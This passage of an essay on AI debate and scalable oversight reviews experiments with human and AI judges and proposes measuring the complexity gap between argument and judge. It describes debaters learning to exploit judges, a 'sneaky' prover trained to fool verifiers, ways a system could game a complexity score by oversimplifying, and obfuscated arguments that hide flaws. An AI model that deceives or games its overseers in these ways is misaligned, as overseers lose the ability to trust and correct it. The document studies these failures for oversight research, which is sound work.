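Most of the models already gave the right answers before the debate, presumably because of their training data, so a debate could mislead them more often than correct them. To imitate judges who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to answer as if they held a true or a false general belief. This lowered accuracy before the debate to around 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4, and it did not significantly help any of the three small open models under any instructions.

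Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater and Gemma too far behind it. But they also assume that people are the furthest behind, and people benefited. Another problem with the explanation is that a person and a small model can be weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 in different ways. The person lacks facts about supersonic aircraft, whereas Gemma may know the facts but lose track of the argument.

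Rahman and colleagues got a much better result from AI judges. Their 68 human participants judged 448 debates, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a persona for each judge, describing that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o reached 78.5% after a debate, well above the people it was imitating, compared with 69.8% without a persona.

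Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In Carro's dataset, the general belief nearly determines the answer to the specific question. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly only 13% of the time before the debate. The beliefs in Rahman's personas did less to determine the answers, because someone can believe that masks work without knowing whether cloth masks filter less than surgical ones. Carro also told models to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if they encountered strong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as contradictory, in which case the results partly measure how it follows instructions.

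Rahman's debaters could cite reference sources, and the human judges could question the debaters, while Carro's human judges only read a transcript. It is less clear why personas helped GPT-4o so much. The debaters could adapt their arguments to the persona, but GPT-4o still scored 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about the persona.

Rahman's result is little evidence of how well a weak judge can supervise a strong system, because GPT-4o was both the judge and the debaters. The one smaller judge in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 70.7%, about the same as GPT-4o without a persona. If the gap in benchmark scores between judge and debaters made these claims harder to judge, the effect was too small to see.

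### Judges that check and judges that defer

Debate is more useful for training if it helps a weaker judge reward the right answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can verify. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. A critic says whether it agrees, and the judge labels the answer right or wrong. Unlike in the studies above, neither the proposer nor the critic is assigned a position to defend. The paper compares this procedure with the same one without the critic.

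Macro-F1 measures success by averaging how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table shows how many points macro-F1 changes when a critic takes part, next to the difference between the share of problems the debater can solve alone and the share the judge can.

| Debater and judge | Task | Difference in problems solved | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
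| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 8.5 points | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 8.7 points | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.2 points | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 31.7 points | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50.0 points | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, yet debate helped one judge and not the other. The pairs that benefited differed from the others in that their critics were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges checked what the critic said. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the verdicts it got right. With a critic, that share dropped to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. The paper presents this explanation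 as a hypothesis, and five pairs are too few to confirm it.

Where debate worked, it made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. The critic's opening statement produced all of this benefit, despite further rounds of rebuttal. The study tested only the labels and didn't train a model on them. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that did include training. In one, debate judged by a weaker AI improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, a team led by Kenton found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task properly) than ordinary AI feedback did.

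Jiang and colleagues tested harder questions, from graduate-level science and other expert examinations, and kept only those on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges answered 19.6% of these questions correctly alone and 49.2% after a debate. They did better, at 57.0%, when they read the two models' cases without any exchange between the models. The exchange may have made the material harder to follow, or it may have made the wrong side more persuasive.

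The same judges reached 62.1% accuracy when the two strong models worked together to resolve their disagreement. The strong models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted their shared answer almost every time, so this result does not show that the judges followed the reasoning better. Always siding with the better of the two models would have given 64.6%. A judge can reach high accuracy by deferring to a system that is usually right, but such a judge offers no protection when the system is wrong.

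### Confirmation bias

Human judges also tend to defer, even when they have time to check. In consultancy experiments the consultant is wrong half the time, but real users mostly deal with systems that are usually right. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants that the model was correct most of the time, though not always. It was correct on 75% of the questions.

In the larger of the two studies, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering one group a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

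The participants reached 74% accuracy, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Accepting every answer without research would have given 75%. Ten other people who worked without AI help averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Complexity doesn't easily explain this. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4's explanation was a short chain of definitions that anyone could follow. A judge can understand every step of an argument and still give too much weight to whatever seems to confirm it.

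Seeing both sides may help a little. In the other study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. That half was right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer did worse. Successful participants may have used their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model otherwise. This strategy will stop working as models come to know nearly everything their judges know.

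### What complexity scores could add

Recchia and colleagues came closer than the other researchers to measuring how well their judges reason. The 192 participants took four tests of numeracy and logic. Their accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and skill at syllogisms (0.15), but not significantly with the other two tests. Neither numeracy nor skill at syllogisms predicted accuracy once the analysis included other factors. This is weak evidence against the idea that a judge's reasoning level matters, because the tests don't measure developmental level, nobody scored the arguments, and many of the questions depended on a specialised fact.

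Researchers could score the reasoning in some existing transcripts without new experiments. Rahman's judges wrote a justification for each verdict, and most judged several times, so their reasoning can be compared with GPT-4o's. The study also includes 144 consultancies in which the judge accepted a wrong answer. If complexity was the problem, then among judges with similar prior beliefs and confidence, these errors should be more common where GPT-4o's argument scored above the judge's own level. If the errors are equally common whatever the gap, missing information or trust in the model would be a better explanation. The judges' scores may partly reflect GPT-4o's reasoning, because they wrote their justifications after reading its arguments and may have borrowed from them.

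Scores for both sides of each debate would also show how often the true answer had the more complex defence. If judges are drawn to complexity, an average accuracy of 58% or 70% could hide high accuracy in those debates and low accuracy in the rest. In the programming experiment, scores could help explain why the gpt-oss judge stopped checking. It may have stopped mainly when the critic's reasoning was more complex than its own, or it may have deferred just as readily to simple criticism.

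Carro's data would probably be less informative about complexity. Only four of the 92 judges went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, and at 100 words a turn, most of the arguments may be at about the same level of complexity. If nearly all the judges had reached that level, the experiment shows how debate works when there is hardly any complexity gap.

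## How could the gap be measured and the measure tested?

Transcripts of past debates may suggest that a complexity gap matters, but they can't settle whether it does, because nobody varied the complexity of the arguments on purpose. A proper test needs one scale for both arguments and judges, and an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed. Researchers who study reading have already built a scale of this kind to match schoolchildren with books.

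### Readers and books on one scale

The Lexile Framework for Reading, made by MetaMetrics, scores texts and readers in the same unit. A text's score depends on how common its words are and how long its sentences are. To define the unit, the developers placed first-grade primers at 200L and an encyclopedia 1,000 units higher.

A reader's number comes from answering questions about texts. Stenner and Stone (2004), in *Does the Reader Comprehend the Text Because the Reader Is Able*, use a thought experiment to explain how that number relates to a text's number. *Harry Potter* measures 880L. If someone turned the book into 1,000 questions, a reader who could answer 750 of them would have a reading ability of 880L. In a typical question, a child reads a passage from *Charlotte's Web* about how much the farm animals hate flies and chooses between "agreed", "gathered", "laughed" and "learned" to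 complete "Everyone ____ about them." Stenner and Stone acknowledge that the 75% is arbitrary. A different percentage would raise or lower all the readers' numbers together.

For readers and texts that don't match, MetaMetrics' *The Lexile Framework for Reading Development and Validity Evidence* (2022) gives a forecast that amounts to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (reader − text) / 225 + 1.1

where P is the share of questions the reader will get right. This is the Rasch model again, with a constant that makes P 75% when the two numbers are equal. A 1000L reader should get about 90% with a 750L text, 50% with a 1250L text and 25% with a 1500L text.

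The forecasts do well on average. In *Causal Rasch models* (2013), Stenner, Fisher and colleagues report on several thousand students who answered about 1.35 million questions on 719 articles. The model predicted that 74.53% of the answers would be correct, and 74.27% were. An average can be right, though, even if the forecasts are too high for hard texts and too low for easy ones. Stenner and colleagues, some of whom work for MetaMetrics, therefore propose a stricter test. If a text becomes 100L harder and its reader becomes 100L better, comprehension should stay the same anywhere on the scale. They argue that only an experiment confirming this trade-off, not a good statistical fit, would show that the units are equal.

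The Lexile scale isn't enough to measure the complexity gap. It rates a text by its words and sentences, so it would probably rate the pompous triage argument as harder than the plain one. It is also imprecise for short texts. The error for a single passage of about 125 words is 178L, enough to change the predicted comprehension of a perfectly matched reader from 75% to 58% or 87%, and a debater's 100-word turn is even shorter. Finally, the scale predicts only comprehension, and a judge can answer every question about what an argument says and still not notice that it is wrong.

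The Lexile scale defines a reader's score by success with texts, so a difference between reader and text has a known meaning. A difference between judge and argument on a developmental scale does not, because the judge's level describes the reasoning the judge produces, not how well the judge evaluates reasoning produced by others. Nobody has established how often a judge at 11.0 can find the flaw in an argument at 11.0; it might be 55% of the time or 95%.

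Commons's definition of stage puts tasks and people on one list, but writing a systematic argument and checking one are different tasks and may belong to different orders. The experiments on moral reasoning suggest that people can often follow more complex reasoning than they can produce. In *Text complexity versus task complexity*, Schneider reports a distinction between a text's complexity, which an index calculates from the text, and its difficulty, which comes from readers' performance or expert judgment. Developmental scales measure complexity, but overseers of AI need to know how difficult an argument is for the people judging it.

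### The error in a gap score

Even if a gap had a known meaning, researchers would have to measure it precisely enough. Suppose an argument's true level is A and its score is off by a, while the judge's true level is J and that score is off by j. Then

measured gap = (A + a) − (J + j) = (A − J) + (a − j)

Subtracting one score from the other does not cancel the errors, because a and j are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. If they are independent, their variances add, so

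error of the gap = √(error of argument score² + error of judge score²)

When two scores have equal errors, the error in the gap between them is 1.414 times the error in either score, as Harvill (1991) explains in *Standard Error of Measurement*. Lectica's scores have a margin of error of 0.20 to 0.25 of a level, so the gap between two of them has a margin of 0.28 to 0.35.

Supervisors and upper-level managers, the lowest and highest grades in Lectica's leadership data, averaged 0.3 of a level apart before their course. If a typical supervisor judged an argument at the level of a typical upper-level manager, the error in the measured gap would be about as large as the gap. If the errors were normally distributed, the measurement would place the argument below the supervisor's level 14% to 20% of the time.

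Lectica's *Role complexity* describes even smaller differences. In its idealised organisation, each layer of jobs covers 0.2 of a level, and most individual roles cover about 0.15. Lectica estimates that an exceptionally effective learner in a supportive workplace needs four to eight years to develop by that much. An error of 0.28 is nearly twice the range that most roles cover.

This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the developer's figures are correct and that the margin is one standard error. If Lectica means a margin that covers 95% of cases, then 0.28 to 0.35 is also a 95% margin, and the gap is about twice as precise as it appears in the comparison. But Lectica's figures come from people's writing, and no one has published a margin for text written by AI.

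Errors that always go in the same direction are harder to deal with than random ones. Harvill points out that a "true" score includes anything that affects the score consistently. A program that overrates polished vocabulary will do so every time, so scoring an argument again won't reveal the mistake. Averaging over many people reduces random errors. The mean score of 57 supervisors, each measured to within 0.25, has an error of only about 0.03. An experiment could therefore detect the effect of a complexity gap even if the scores were too rough for deciding whether a particular judge should hear a particular argument.

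### An experiment

The experiment would begin by scoring the judges. Few adults reason at the metasystematic order, so researchers might recruit one group near level 10 and another near level 11. They should score each volunteer twice, on different writing, because people with extreme scores are partly people whose errors happened to be large. Harvill gives the correction:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

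If the volunteers average 10.5 and reliability is 0.7, someone who scores 10.0 is probably nearer 10.15, and someone who scores 11.0 is nearer 10.85. Two groups with those scores would look one level apart but really differ by 0.7. A second score, not used to select the groups, would show the real difference.

The researchers would also record each judge's schooling, vocabulary, reading ability and knowledge of the subject. They would ask what the judge already believes about the conclusion, which Carro and colleagues consider essential for separating the effect of a debate from the effect of prior knowledge.

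The next step is to assemble pairs of nearly identical arguments, one sound and one flawed. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 such pairs to test AI models. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and altered each one so that the experiment no longer supported its intended claim. The typical description was about 1,050 words, and the typical alteration changed 2% of the text. Their method was to plan each flaw before editing the prose, then check that a reader could detect it without looking up the original paper and that no odd wording gave it away.

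The triage arguments could provide pairs at three levels. These edits are invented:

| Order | Sound version | Flawed version | Why the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | In last year's trial, the sickest patients saw a doctor sooner. | In last year's trial, patients with minor injuries saw a doctor sooner. | The argument is that speed saves very sick patients, and the trial no longer shows that they were seen sooner. |
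| 11 | This hospital has doctors to spare at almost all hours. | This hospital's doctors are fully occupied at almost all hours. | By the argument's own account, false alarms may then cost more lives than the tool saves. |
| 12 | The hospital uses the nurses' reasons to correct the tool. | The hospital files the nurses' reasons with the patients' records. | Mistakes come to light but no longer change later decisions, which both standards require. |

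Each flaw has to be in the step that gives the argument its level. If the order 12 argument contained a mistake in arithmetic, a judge at level 10 could catch it and would seem to have handled the complexity. A flaw can also be more complex than the argument that contains it. The argument that compared total cures for two drugs was simple, but to see why it was wrong, a judge had to consider how ill the patients were and who got which drug. Researchers should therefore have the flaws scored as well as the arguments, by asking what someone would need to say to explain each flaw.

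Even careful construction will produce some bad pairs. When people with graduate training checked a sample of the *Tampered ML* pairs, the results implied that 86% of all pairs were valid. Losing one in seven would do too much damage to an experiment with only a few dozen arguments, so experts would have to check every pair. *Tampered ML* also left out pairs that a group of models had found easy. That makes sense for a benchmark, but here it would distort the relation between complexity and difficulty that the experiment is meant to reveal.

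All the arguments should be the same length, which means adding relevant detail to the simpler ones. They should also have similar readability scores. These scores have a large error for short passages, so matching the averages is more realistic than matching individual texts. Twenty short arguments at each level would reduce the error of the average Lexile score to about 40L. Matching sentence length does not guarantee equal difficulty, and MetaMetrics warns that shortening sentences can make a text harder. To equalise knowledge, every judge would get the same page of facts about hospitals and triage and could consult it throughout.

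Some arguments should have a harmless edit in place of the flaw, because judges might react to any change in the text. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used this control with programs that write peer reviews. Harmless edits to a paper had almost no average effect on most programs' reviews, but edits that broke the paper's logic had no statistically significant effect on any program's reviews either.

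Each judge would then read one version of each argument, decide whether the conclusion follows, and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Showing one version at a time resembles a consultancy and avoids order effects. When *Tampered ML* presented both versions together, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 chose the sound one about 66% of the time, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Judges who call an argument flawed should also mark the sentence where it goes wrong, so that lucky guesses don't count as detection.

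### Results that would support or refute the measure

Every judge has to read arguments at several levels. Stenner and Stone criticise studies in which all the readers get the same text, because the better readers then also understand the text better, and researchers can't tell whether reading ability or comprehension explains the result. Similarly, if every argument were at level 12, the gap would be 12 minus the judge's level and could not predict anything that the judge's level didn't.

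The invented figures below show four possible outcomes. Each figure is the percentage of correct verdicts after adjusting for knowledge, schooling, vocabulary and prior belief. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judges | Arguments | Gap | The gap matters | Only the judge's level matters | Only the argument's level matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 78 | 66 | 80 | 70 |
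| 10 | 11 | 1 | 64 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 55 | 66 | 60 | 69 |
| 11 | 10 | −1 | 88 | 78 | 81 | 71 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 77 | 77 | 69 | 70 |
| 11 | 12 | 1 | 65 | 78 | 61 | 70 |

If the gap matters, accuracy falls as it widens, and equal gaps produce nearly equal accuracy at different points on the scale. For example, judges at 10 would be about as accurate with arguments at 10 as judges at 11 would be with arguments at 11. Stenner and colleagues ask for this trade-off. If accuracy fell as the gap widened but these two zero-gap groups scored 78% and 66%, the measure could still be useful for ranking combinations of judge and argument, though a gap of 1 would not have a fixed meaning.

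Any of the results in the other three columns would refute the idea that the gap matters. If only the judge's level matters, researchers have a general test of ability and no reason to score arguments. If only the argument's level matters, complex arguments are equally hard for both groups, and choosing judges by level won't help. If neither matters, the scores are unrelated to catching flaws of this kind.

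With 60 judges in each group and 12 pairs at each level, every figure in the table would be based on 720 verdicts. Chance alone would shift a figure by about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because verdicts by the same judge tend to be similar. Differences of 10 points would be easy to distinguish from chance.

A flat result could also mean that the experiment was too insensitive to detect an effect. To check, the researchers could withhold the page of facts from some judges on arguments that depend on it. If withholding the facts lowered accuracy but the complexity gap did not, they could conclude that the judges' problem was knowledge. If neither had any effect, the researchers would learn little about complexity.

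Judges' confidence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose judges facing a gap of 1 are right 64% of the time. If their average confidence is 65%, they know roughly how often they are right, and asking them how sure they are would be easier than scoring anybody's reasoning. If it is 85%, they don't realize how often they are wrong, and a score that predicted this would be valuable. The gap therefore has to predict errors that the judges' own confidence doesn't. Researchers should set this condition and the smallest effect they would count as useful in advance, then test the predictions on new judges and a second subject. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the analysis until the gap seemed to predict errors.

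### Why agreement among AI scorers is not enough

Agreement among several language models is not enough reason to trust their scores, as the near-perfect agreement among five models in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (August 2026) shows. Researchers will be tempted to rely on such agreement because scoring hundreds of arguments by hand is slow.

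That agreement figure is based on only 44 of the study's 4,238 decision scenarios, those for which all five models returned usable ratings. In a larger group of 220, the models agreed less about more complex scenarios (r = −0.44), and complex arguments are the ones overseers most need to score correctly.

The study also scored complexity with a fixed formula, separate from the five models. One part of the formula rates how many elements of a scenario a person has to consider together, which is the closest the study comes to measuring how reasoning is organised. Simple scenarios scored too high on this part, so the researchers had to reverse the raw ratings. Even after the reversal, it accounted for about 2% of the variation in the total. A scale can give very consistent results while barely measuring the property that makes an argument hard to follow.

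The study acknowledges that agreement among models shows consistency but not correctness, and it proposes later comparisons with expert ratings, decision times and error rates. Its corresponding author has a commercial interest in a platform that uses the method.

Reading research sets a higher standard. Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer (2018), in *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools*, hold that counts of word frequency or sentence length are valid only to the extent that they predict a good outside criterion, and that researchers have long agreed this criterion should be readers' comprehension. A measure tied to readers can also expose a scorer's mistakes. When MetaMetrics asked ChatGPT for the Lexile measures of two very simple texts, ChatGPT ranked them correctly but placed both far too high, answering 290 for a text that measures 50L and 380 for one that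 measures 100L. Other models that had learned from similar web pages might make the same mistake, and a researcher who compared the models only with one another would take their agreement as confirmation.

For the complexity gap, the corresponding criterion is whether judges can tell sound arguments from flawed ones. The experiment above could use AI scores if trained people also scored a good share of the arguments and the AI scores predicted the judges' errors.

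### Testing the judges directly

The simplest way to find out whether someone can judge a certain kind of argument is to test them on examples. An organisation could assemble 40 arguments about hospital policy, put a known flaw in half of them, and count how many a candidate judge gets right. This needs no theory of development and no trained scorers. A judge who gets 28 right has an accuracy of 70%, with a standard error of about 7 points.

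*Tampered ML* is a test of this sort for AI judges. Ebadian and colleagues found that the best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose the sound design in both orders for 78% to 79% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When models chose wrongly, they tended to prefer flawed designs that seemed more specific, more open about their procedures or more conventional. In one case, a model favoured a flawed proposal because it openly disclosed that information was leaking into the experiment. A judge can make that mistake however complex the argument is, so a direct test would detect it but a complexity score would not.

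Direct tests also have limits. Candidates who know that half the arguments contain a flaw will look harder than they would at work, where most arguments may be sound. Planted flaws may also differ from those an AI system produces when training rewards it for persuading people. Candidates who can find flaws in arguments about hospital policy may not find them in arguments about protein folding, so each subject needs a new test, written by people who know where the flaws are. Nobody can write such a test for arguments that no available expert can check.

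A valid complexity score would be most useful on subjects that even experts can't judge, because it could be calculated for an argument whose soundness is unknown. But it first has to be shown to work on arguments whose soundness is known. If a short direct test predicts a judge's later mistakes as well as the gap does, and adding the gap doesn't improve the prediction, there is no reason to use developmental scoring on ordinary subjects and little reason to trust it on subjects beyond the experts.

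The two methods could also be combined, much as MetaMetrics did for reading. Researchers would collect many judges' verdicts on many arguments and use a Rasch analysis to estimate how hard each argument was to judge, without using its complexity score. They would then check whether the complexity scores predict those difficulties. When MetaMetrics did this with 200 reading questions and 3,026 students, the correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was 0.92. No comparable figure exists for how well any developmental scale predicts the difficulty of judging arguments.

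## What could a complexity score do for debate and other oversight methods?

Even a well-tested gap score might matter less in a debate than in a consultancy, because a debate judge should only need to assess the one step that the debaters end up disputing. If this works, a judge could reach the right verdict on an argument far too complex for them to follow in full.

### From a hard question to one small step

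*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete case would compare beaches, temperatures and every other destination, but the debaters follow a single line of argument, and whoever abandons it loses. If both are strong players, a debater who runs out of replies probably had no better line. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim the paper leaves to experiments.

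A more exact example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge only has to check Alice's sums and test whether that number is prime.

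Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q, and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means she has a statement that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Further rounds add more layers of "there is" and "for all". With enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debate, the judge could answer only questions in P, the problems an algorithm can solve quickly.

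"Complexity" in this theorem refers to computing time and memory, which is closer to horizontal complexity than to hierarchical complexity. The algorithm H also never misunderstands a statement, whereas a person might. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ask whether people will understand the debates, and imagine one about a proof thousands of pages long to show what could go wrong. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether something called a free functor is unique. They agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could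 slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

If the theory is right, researchers should score the last disputed step and compare that score with the judge's level. The usual method scores a text by its most complex combination of ideas, so it could put a transcript at order 12 when the judge only has to settle a question at order 9.

### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Developmental psychology gives a reason to doubt that every argument can be broken into parts in this way. A higher-order action is defined as one that organises simpler actions to achieve something they can't achieve separately. A judge may therefore check every part of an argument without checking how the parts fit together.

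The same theory supports the case for debate. *Hierarchical growth in neural networks structure* (Leite, Mota and colleagues, 2023), which Commons co-wrote, defines a task's order as the number of recursions needed to reach its basic elements. So even a very complex task breaks down, layer by layer, into simple ones.

Leite and colleagues show where the difficulty lies with a classic test in which children see a beam with weights on both sides of a pivot and predict which side will fall. Children can solve some problems by adding each side's weights and distances, which is a task at the abstract order. Harder problems require multiplying weight by distance, at the formal order. When each side has two sets of weights, the child has to multiply each weight by its distance and add the products, at the systematic order.

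Suppose the left side of a balance beam has a weight of 3 at distance 4 and a weight of 2 at distance 5, and the right side has 5 at distance 3 and 1 at distance 6. The products add up to 22 on the left and 21 on the right, so the left side falls. A judge who adds all the numbers gets 14 and 15, and expects the right side to fall. If the debaters disagree only about whether 3 × 4 is 12, this judge can settle it. But if they disagree about whether to multiply at all, the judge has to evaluate the rule for combining the numbers.

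An experiment might help the judge. A weight of 4 at distance 1 balances a weight of 2 at distance 2, but someone who adds weight and distance gets 5 and 4 and would expect the beam to tip. The judge can watch the beam stay level and learn that adding is wrong, without understanding why. Working out the correct rule for every beam from a few such demonstrations takes more reasoning.

A debate can therefore end on one of the parts or on the step that combines them, and the judge must be able to decide either. Counting primes suits debate well because the combining step is always addition. Irving and colleagues write that debate can combine evidence perfectly when the operation is as simple as addition, but may not work in general. More complex arguments may depend on methods of reasoning unfamiliar to people, and a debater would first have to convince the judge that those methods are sound.

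Both positions came up in a discussion below *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 summary by Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan of their team's work. A commenter called bhauth imagined an inventor showing your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't know the physics and is impressed when the inventor plugs something in and it works.

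Shah replied that you could keep dividing your claim into smaller ones until you reached the result of an experiment that your boss could perform. Bhauth objected that no practical number of experiments would lead to the general conclusion without abstractions like energy and entropy, which the boss lacks. Shah agreed but didn't see why it mattered, because debate aims to produce good oversight "without giving the judge an understanding of those claims". Shah said you could argue only about the claim that the inventor disputes, such as the conservation of energy, and divide it into claims about how often physicists have tested the principle and what they found. Bhauth then asked what would happen if the boss wanted to know what energy is and nobody could explain it.

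Shah didn't think debate had to cope with that case, because he doubted such a large gap would arise. He did not expect judges with unlimited time and explanation to find the debaters' concepts impossible to understand. He also wanted to "bootstrap alignment", so that the gap between debaters and judge stays fairly small at each stage. Bhauth thought such gaps already exist between people. Shah replied that human disagreements involve far less time and explanation than he had in mind.

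*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* limits the gap in a similar way. It assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman and that a company uses it internally for work where a few mistakes are acceptable.

Nobody in this exchange had a measure of how large a gap is too large. Providing one is probably the most useful thing a validated complexity score could do, because a plan to keep gaps small needs a way to tell when one has grown. A new model might score only slightly higher than the last on a benchmark, even though its arguments have begun to depend on a kind of combination that its judges can't assess. But if bhauth is right about concepts, the complexity score would also have to detect a missing concept, which is partly a matter of knowledge.

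### Warnings, judges and simpler versions

The most obvious use for a complexity score is as a warning. If the last step of a debate scores well above the judge, the organisers could pass it to another judge or record the question as undecided. Irving and colleagues already want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled, but only if the debater argues this successfully, since otherwise debaters could win by pleading ignorance about everything. A complexity score would give the judge some independent evidence about that claim.

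Warnings would often be wrong near the threshold. Suppose the organisers issue a warning when the measured gap reaches 1, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.3. An argument with a true gap of 0.7 would trigger a warning 16% of the time, and an argument with a true gap of 1.3 would fail to trigger one equally often. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, which is easier. If the judge is still switching sides at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question, whether or not complexity is the cause.

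A score might also help in choosing judges. Irving and colleagues worry that people will believe whatever fits their existing views, and they propose majority votes, training, and giving more weight to people who judge well. They cite a 1997 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much prior beliefs would bias people's evaluation of arguments. The study is a precedent for predicting judges' errors from tests, though the errors came from bias and the tests didn't measure developmental level. In training, a score would be more useful for choosing practice arguments than as a target, because adults' levels rise so slowly.

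An organisation could also ask the AI system to restate its argument at the judge's level. The systematic argument for the hospital triage tool is that it saves lives if there are enough doctors to deal with false alarms. A version at the formal order might be that the tool finds the sickest patients sooner, so the hospital should use it. This is easier to follow, but it leaves out the condition about staffing. A judge who approved it would also be approving the tool for a crowded night shift, when it might do more harm than good.

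A more careful restatement would turn the condition into a rule, such as "Use the tool only when at least six doctors are on duty." Any nurse could apply that rule, but checking whether six is the right number still requires weighing missed patients against false alarms at different staffing levels. The restatement makes the conclusion easier to use but not much easier to verify. The opposing debater could point out what a restatement omits, and the judge would then have to decide whether the omission matters.

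### Training systems to write checkable arguments

Developers can reward a system for arguments that are easy to check, instead of asking for a simpler version afterwards. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on grade-school mathematics problems, using a "prover-verifier game". They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated the cycle so that the verifier faced increasingly deceptive solutions.

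They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. Over the course of the game, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The training therefore made correct solutions clearer, but it also produced a model whose wrong solutions were better at fooling people.

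The researchers could train Kirchner's verifier because they knew the correct answers. The 2026 experiments on code and logic puzzles also used problems with known answers, but they used a critic to help the judge instead of training a model to write clear solutions. A complexity score needs no answer key, so a developer might reward low scores on questions that nobody can check, but this would favor simple arguments whether or not they were true.

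Suppose a system's reward is the judge's chance of approving its argument, minus 0.1 for each complexity level the argument is above the judge's. If the judge is at level 10, a sound argument at level 11 with a 70% chance of approval gets a reward of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, while a false argument at level 10 with a 65% chance gets 0.65. Without the penalty, the sound argument would get the higher reward, so the penalty teaches the system to oversimplify.

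The system could also lower its score without changing its argument much. If the scorer counts vocabulary, as CLAS does in a sophisticated way, replacing "systemic trade-offs" with everyday words might be enough. That would work less well on a language model that looks for sentences connecting several ideas, but the system could delete those sentences and leave readers to make the connections themselves. An error in one of those connections would then be harder to find, because the text would no longer state it.

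For these reasons, a score is safer as a check that is not used in training. Even then, developers who repeatedly adjust a system until its scores look good are training against the score, only more slowly. They would need to keep testing whether judges still make fewer mistakes when the score is low.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Some arguments defeat judges even though every step is simple. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called it *obfuscated arguments*. The dishonest debater builds a large argument with a flaw somewhere in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but has no practical way to find the flawed step, and loses because a debater has to name that step to win.

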